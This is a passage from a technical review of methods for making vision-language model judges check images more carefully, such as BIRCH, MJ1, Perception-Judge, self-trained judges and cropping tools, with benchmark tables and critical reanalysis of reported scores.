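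The pointwise critic beat the pairwise critic by 9.1 points on hallucination, possibly because a judge that sees one answer at a time can't be swayed by a more detailed competing answer. The pairwise critic did better on reasoning, scoring 60.0%, possibly because seeing two solutions side by side shows where they differ.

Part of the gain probably comes from how Li and colleagues built the benchmark. They selected the general and hallucination pairs based on the mistakes of four models, one of which was a sister version of LLaVA-OneVision. Almost any change to such a model will raise its score toward 50%. Replacing half of the untrained model's verdicts with coin tosses would raise its accuracy from 38.2% to 44.1%. On the full set of reasoning pairs, which did not go through this filter, the untrained model scored 57.1%, so the pairwise critic's 60.0% is only a small improvement.

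A benchmark without this filter is a better measure of the critic's ability. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, Park and colleagues list pairwise accuracies, excluding ties, of 68.9% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic and 73.6% for GPT-4o.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues developed the prompting method BIRCH to counter informativeness bias, a judge's tendency to prefer the more informative answer even when it is wrong. The judge first corrects both answers against the image, then merges the corrected versions into a single reference and compares the original answers with it.

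In the rowing boat example, answer A says "Four", and answer B describes five wooden boats tied up in a small fishing harbour. The judge would correct B's count to four, keep the detail that the boats are wooden, and note that the photograph doesn't show whether this is a fishing harbour. In the final comparison, B's count of five conflicts with the reference, but B loses no credit for saying the boats are wooden.

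The table shows how GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge changed, in percent. In the second row, the judge used its own answer to the question as the reference.

| Method | All pairs | Richer answer is better | Richer answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

The judge's own answer works less well as a reference because it is usually shorter than the candidates, and the judge then treats correct details missing from it as mistakes. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the judge rejected an answer for stating a sign's position, which was correct but missing from the reference.

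A caption has the opposite weakness. The judge writes it before considering the candidates' claims, so the caption may describe the jetty and the weather but omit the number of boats tied up. The judge then has nothing in writing to contradict the false count and tends to accept it. With a caption, GPT-4o scored 65.8%, slightly below its result with the ordinary prompt. BIRCH avoids both problems because the reference covers the same details as the answers.

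All eight judges in the study improved on both benchmarks, by between 2.6 and 9.8 points. The stronger models generally gained more, probably because they make better corrections. GPT-5 rated the texts for correctness. The original answers averaged 3.1 and 3.2, the references written by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4, and those written by the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.7. BIRCH can't compensate for poor vision, because a judge that miscounts the boats as five would change the right answer to five and then prefer the wrong one.

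The comparison is fair in that all the methods were scored against the same labels, but Zou and colleagues had revised some of those labels by hand. If their revisions gave more weight to visual correctness than the original annotators did, they would favour a method designed to do the same. GPT-4o also gained 5.8 points on VL-RewardBench, where some labels had again been revised.

BIRCH needs one extra call to the model because the judge corrects and merges the answers in a single pass. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B as the judge, the time per pair rose from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

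GPT-4o still picks the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs where the richer answer is worse. Zou and colleagues identify two reasons. The judge can miss a false claim while correcting the answers, which leaves the claim in the reference, and even with an accurate reference it sometimes prefers the richer answer. But accuracy rose both on these pairs and on pairs where the richer answer is better, so the improvement is more than a shift in preference from detail to caution.

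### Writing down observations before the verdict

Kumar and colleagues trained a judge, MJ1, to work in a fixed order. It describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks those claims against its description, evaluates both answers against a set of criteria, and scores each from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed. This order is meant to get the visual work done before a long text can draw attention away from the image.

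Prompting an untrained model to follow these steps raised its accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on reasoning. For MJ1, Kumar and colleagues first trained the model to imitate written examples of the procedure and then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes a group of judgments on the same pair, and a program gives each one a reward $R_i$. Training then makes a judgment more or less likely according to its advantage over the group's average,

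$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{j \in G} R_j,$$

where $G$ is the group. For MJ1, the reward is a sum of up to 0.2 points for following the format, 1 point for a verdict that matches the preference label, and 1 point for consistency.

To test consistency, the program swaps the two answers in the prompt and in the judge's notes, and the judge then rewrites only its evaluation and scores. If it preferred the first answer before, it should now prefer the second. Before Kumar and colleagues added a reward for this consistency, the model picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the better answer was equally likely to be in either position. A judge with that bias must be wrong on at least a sixth of the pairs. With the reward, the model picked the first and second answers almost equally often.

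MJ1 averaged 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for the model it started from.

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, untrained | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

MJ1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about as large as the standard error of either average, and it trails Gemini on interleaved generation and reasoning. The result is still impressive, because MJ1 uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its gain on interleaved generation is good evidence that the training generalises, since none of the 70,000 training examples came from that task. About 50,000 concerned generated or edited images, and the other 20,000 were the RLAIF-V pairs.

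It is unclear how much the checking procedure contributed, because Kumar and colleagues do not report results for a judge trained on the same data without the observation steps or without the consistency reward. The gains from prompting alone are small compared with the overall gain of 18.5 points, so ordinary training on preference labels may account for most of the improvement.

Kumar and colleagues also caution that a judge can be consistent without relying on the image. It could write plausible observations that have nothing to do with the image and still reverse its verdict correctly after the swap. They call this "consistency theater" and consider it unlikely but can't rule it out. The swap is also a weak safeguard against false observations because the judge's notes stay the same. A judge that wrongly noted five tied boats would prefer the wrong answer in both orders and pass. Only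 the reward for matching the preference label discourages that mistake, and Kumar and colleagues point out that this reward encourages use of the image only if some training pairs are impossible to judge from the text.

### Training on altered answers

Park and colleagues created such pairs deliberately. They started with correct answers from MMPR, a preference dataset, and had a model make two altered versions of each, one with only a perception error and one with a reasoning error as well. A program compared the altered answer with the known correct one to confirm that each visual edit had worked.

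They then trained a judge, Perception-Judge, to rank the correct answer first, the answer with only a perception error second, and the answer with both errors last. In the rope example, that order is eight ropes (correct), ten (a wrong boat count) and seven (a wrong boat count and wrong arithmetic). The judge's reward depends on how close its ranking is to the intended one.

| Judge's ranking, best first | Reward |
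|---|---|
| Eight, ten, seven | 1 |
| Eight, seven, ten | 2/3 |
| Ten, eight, seven | 2/3 |
| Ten, seven, eight | 1/3 |
| Seven, eight, ten | 1/3 |
| Seven, ten, eight | 0 |

In effect, the judge loses a third of a point for each pair of answers it puts in the wrong order. It therefore loses as much for swapping the two wrong answers as for ranking the ten-rope answer above the correct one, although the second mistake is the one the method is meant to prevent.

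The training reduced Flex-Judge-VL-7B's error rate on answers with only a perception error from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors that Park and colleagues attribute to response anchoring fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of verdicts, and those they attribute to misperception fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. Anchoring errors fell more, which fits the purpose of the training. But the errors in the test answers were planted in the same way as those in the training data, so the judge may have learned to recognise that kind of edit.

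The improvement was much smaller on answers that VLMs wrote without planted errors. Park and colleagues compared three ways of training Flex-Judge-VL-7B, each with 10,000 examples, and measured each version's agreement with human annotators on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Training data and reward | Correlation with human scores | Pairwise accuracy without ties (%) | Distance from human ranking (lower is better) |
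|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.404 | 62.3 | 0.517 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.454 | 64.1 | 0.515 |
| Altered answers in pairs | 0.458 | 64.4 | 0.513 |
| Altered answers, ranking reward | 0.476 | 64.8 | 0.500 |

Ordinary preference pairs produced 1.8 of the 2.5 points gained in pairwise accuracy. Using altered answers in pairs added 0.3 points, and the ranking reward added another 0.4. The ranking reward did, however, produce most of the improvement in ranking.

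Park and colleagues also say their judge is comparable to GPT-4o at scoring single answers, but their results by dataset do not support this. They report an average correlation of 0.466 for the Flex-based judge, while the plain mean of its 14 dataset results is 0.350. GPT-4o's reported average, 0.439, is the plain mean. Perhaps they pooled the answers from all datasets for their own judge before calculating the correlation. On the plain mean, training raised the judge's correlation from 0.303 to 0.350, which is still well below GPT-4o's.

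### Training against text-only shortcuts

A judge can learn to rely on wording instead of the image if wording alone often reveals the better answer in its preference data. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) calls these cues text-only shortcuts. They work on new pairs that resemble the training data but fail when the preferred answers have a different style. The study measures the effect of this reliance as the drop in a reward model's accuracy when the shortcuts stop working.

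Its remedy shifts the training distribution toward examples that require the image. Suppose a model can judge 80 of 100 training pairs correctly by always preferring the longer answer. Training then gives it little incentive to learn anything else. If the other 20 pairs count four times as much, they carry the same total weight as the 80, and the rule's weighted accuracy falls to 50%.

The study trained reward models on one kind of data and tested them on others, in six combinations. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% with standard training to 78.5% with the new method, and the models lost less accuracy when the text cues failed. This is some of the best evidence that better training can reduce reliance on wording, because the test data differed from the training data. A model whose vision is too poor can still misjudge the pairs that need the image, even if training gives those pairs more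 weight.

### Training without human labels

Human preference labels are expensive, and the answers they describe soon become outdated as models improve. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* had Llama-3.2-11B make its own training pairs. For questions with short answers, the model answered each one 16 times. If at least five answers agreed, the most common answer became the preferred one, and a different answer, chosen at random, became the rejected one. For captions and other long answers, the model inserted errors into its own text, for example by changing a downtown of glass skyscrapers into a suburb of brick houses.

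The model then judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its written reasons only when it chose the intended answer both times. They fine-tuned the model on these reasons and repeated the process with the improved judge. The share of data that passed the check rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round.

After four rounds, accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8% according to the paper's results, though its abstract gives 51%. The starting figure is lower than the 42.8% that Li and colleagues measured for the same model. The gains were about 21 points each on the general and hallucination pairs but only 4.7 on reasoning. On Multimodal RewardBench, overall accuracy rose by just 4 points, from 49.9% to 53.9%.

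The large gains therefore occur only on pairs that passed the small-model filter, as with LLaVA-Critic. Llama was not one of the filter models, but it shared many of their wrong preferences. Some of its improvement on these pairs may come from losing those preferences without learning to check images much better.

On Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy improved most on short-answer visual questions, from 56.5% to 68.9%. Accuracy on safety barely changed, which is unsurprising because the training pairs contained no harmful answers. Accuracy in judging whether captions from the NoCaps image collection were correct fell from 58% to 52%. The researchers suspect the NoCaps images were too different from those used in training.

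Treating the model's most common answer as correct worked better than using the known correct answers, partly because more examples passed the check. The researchers also note that a correct verdict can come with bad reasons. In one example, the judge favoured the right answer for its style and missed a text-copying error in the other. Keeping only correct verdicts does not remove such cases, so this training can reinforce bad reasoning.

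### Reinforcement-trained judges and the best recent scores

Several groups have trained judges to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *MSRL* explains that this training rewards a judgment more when its verdict matches the preference label. The paper adds that the training is hard to scale because labelled multimodal pairs are scarce. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding that text judges benefit less from imitating written examples when judging requires more reasoning, which is one argument for reinforcement learning.

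*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents UnifiedReward-Think, which judges both answers about images and generated images. In training, a cold start first teaches the model to write out its reasoning, rejection sampling then keeps suitable judgments for further training, and GRPO finally refines the result. The trained judge also performed well when it gave a verdict without writing out its reasons, so some of the benefit comes from what it learned in training rather than from the extra text.

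*R1-Reward* (2025) reports that another judge trained with reinforcement learning scored 71.9% on VL-RewardBench. When the judge was sampled 15 times per pair, at least one verdict was right in nearly 100% of cases, which the paper presents as a sign of further potential. This is weak evidence, because 15 coin tosses would include a correct verdict in 99.997% of cases. To benefit from the extra samples, a developer needs a way to tell which verdict is right, and majority voting does this only for pairs that the judge already usually gets right.

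*Rationale Matters* reported in March 2026 that Proxy-GRM scored 75.2% on VL-RewardBench, among the highest published scores. This judge writes its own evaluation criteria first, and a second model, the proxy, guides how it learns to write them. The table shows overall scores in percent as the papers report them, except for UnifiedReward-Think, whose score is calculated from the gap given in *Rationale Matters*.

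| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-GRM, best version | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 73.8 | – |
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 82.2 |
| Self-trained Llama-3.2-11B | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024), no judge training | 62.4 | 71.3 |

The VL-RewardBench scores may not all be averaged the same way. *Learning What Matters* reports that Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores 73.0% when every pair counts equally and 68.8% when every category does. The averaging method also affects what Proxy-GRM's overall score implies about its weaker categories, since it reached 93.1% on hallucination. If the overall score counts every pair equally, Proxy-GRM was right on only about 49% of the general and reasoning pairs combined. If it is the mean of the three categories, the general and reasoning scores average about 66%.

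The high hallucination scores should also be checked for overlap with training data, because 326 of the benchmark's pairs occur in RLAIF-V, a common source of training pairs for judges. Proxy-GRM beat closed models by 13 to 15 points on Multimodal RewardBench, but those models score about the same as the leading models of 2024, so the margin doesn't show that Proxy-GRM beats current models.

### Cropping and zooming

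Making better use of the image doesn't help a judge if the encoder has lost the relevant detail. A tool that enlarges part of the image can help preserve that detail. Gemma 3, for example, turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 256 visual tokens, so a sign measuring 224 × 224 pixels gets only 16 of them. If the judge crops the image to the sign and enlarges it to full size, the sign gets all 256. More of the information in the original file then reaches the language model, although the crop itself adds none.

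*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang et al., 2026) trains a judge that decides when to crop an image or retrieve a page from a long document, so it can check small visual details and compare claims with evidence spread over several pages. According to a published summary, training used two stages of GRPO, the first to encourage tool use and the second to improve accuracy. The summary reports that the 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 16.2% on reward benchmarks, 9.6% on tasks that involve working with images, and 4.2% on general reasoning.

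*VR-Thinker* applies a similar idea to judging generated visual content. If a judge receives all its visual input at the start, the input takes up so much space that only a few frames fit, and the judge may lose information from them as it reasons. VR-Thinker can request visual evidence during reasoning and keeps a limited amount in memory. Like MJ1, it addresses the fading of visual information, but it can return to the visual input, while MJ1 has to rely on its first description.

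Cropping is most useful when an answer refers to something in a specific place, such as a name supposedly written on a bench. It helps less with confirming that something is absent, because the judge would have to crop every part of the image. A judge with response anchoring might also check only the places that a false answer mentions.

### Whether the gains carry over

R1-Reward and Proxy-GRM both beat the 2024 version of GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, so their improvement is not specific to one benchmark. *R1-Reward* also states that Multimodal RewardBench overlaps very little with the model's training data. By contrast, most of the self-trained Llama judge's gain on VL-RewardBench disappeared on Multimodal RewardBench. A higher score on VL-RewardBench alone is therefore weak evidence of better judging, especially for a model that started below 50%.

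Better benchmark scores may not lead to better answer selection either. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that a reward model's rank on benchmarks did not predict its rank in best-of-N selection. Zou et al., Kumar et al. and Park et al. all tested their methods on answers with human labels or planted errors, so their results don't show how much a developer would gain by using these judges to select answers. The number of model calls is also a problem for BIRCH. Comparing every pair of eight drafts takes 28 comparisons, or 56 calls with the correction step. A developer could instead merge corrections of all eight drafts into one reference, but the drafts may share a mistake that the judge also misses.

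Training a model to judge can also improve its own answers directly, without using it to select among candidates, according to *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025). The study trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on 40,000 judging examples and then had it answer questions itself. The model improved considerably and matched or surpassed several models trained specifically for visual reasoning. Learning to judge evidently develops skills that are useful for answering, so a trained judge's higher score on pairs with one correct solution may come partly from solving the problems better, and not only from checking the answers more carefully.

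Testing these judges in training is harder, because it requires training another model with each one. *BaseReward* (2025) set up such a test for its own scalar reward model, using R1-Reward as the main comparison. A scalar model can score each answer directly, while R1-Reward had to compare answers in pairs to produce rewards. In one version of the test, an answer that exactly matched the known solution received the full reward, and the reward model scored the rest from 0 to 1. This protects correct answers from being misjudged, but a wrong answer can still earn nearly as much if it describes the image convincingly and the judge doesn't notice the mistake.
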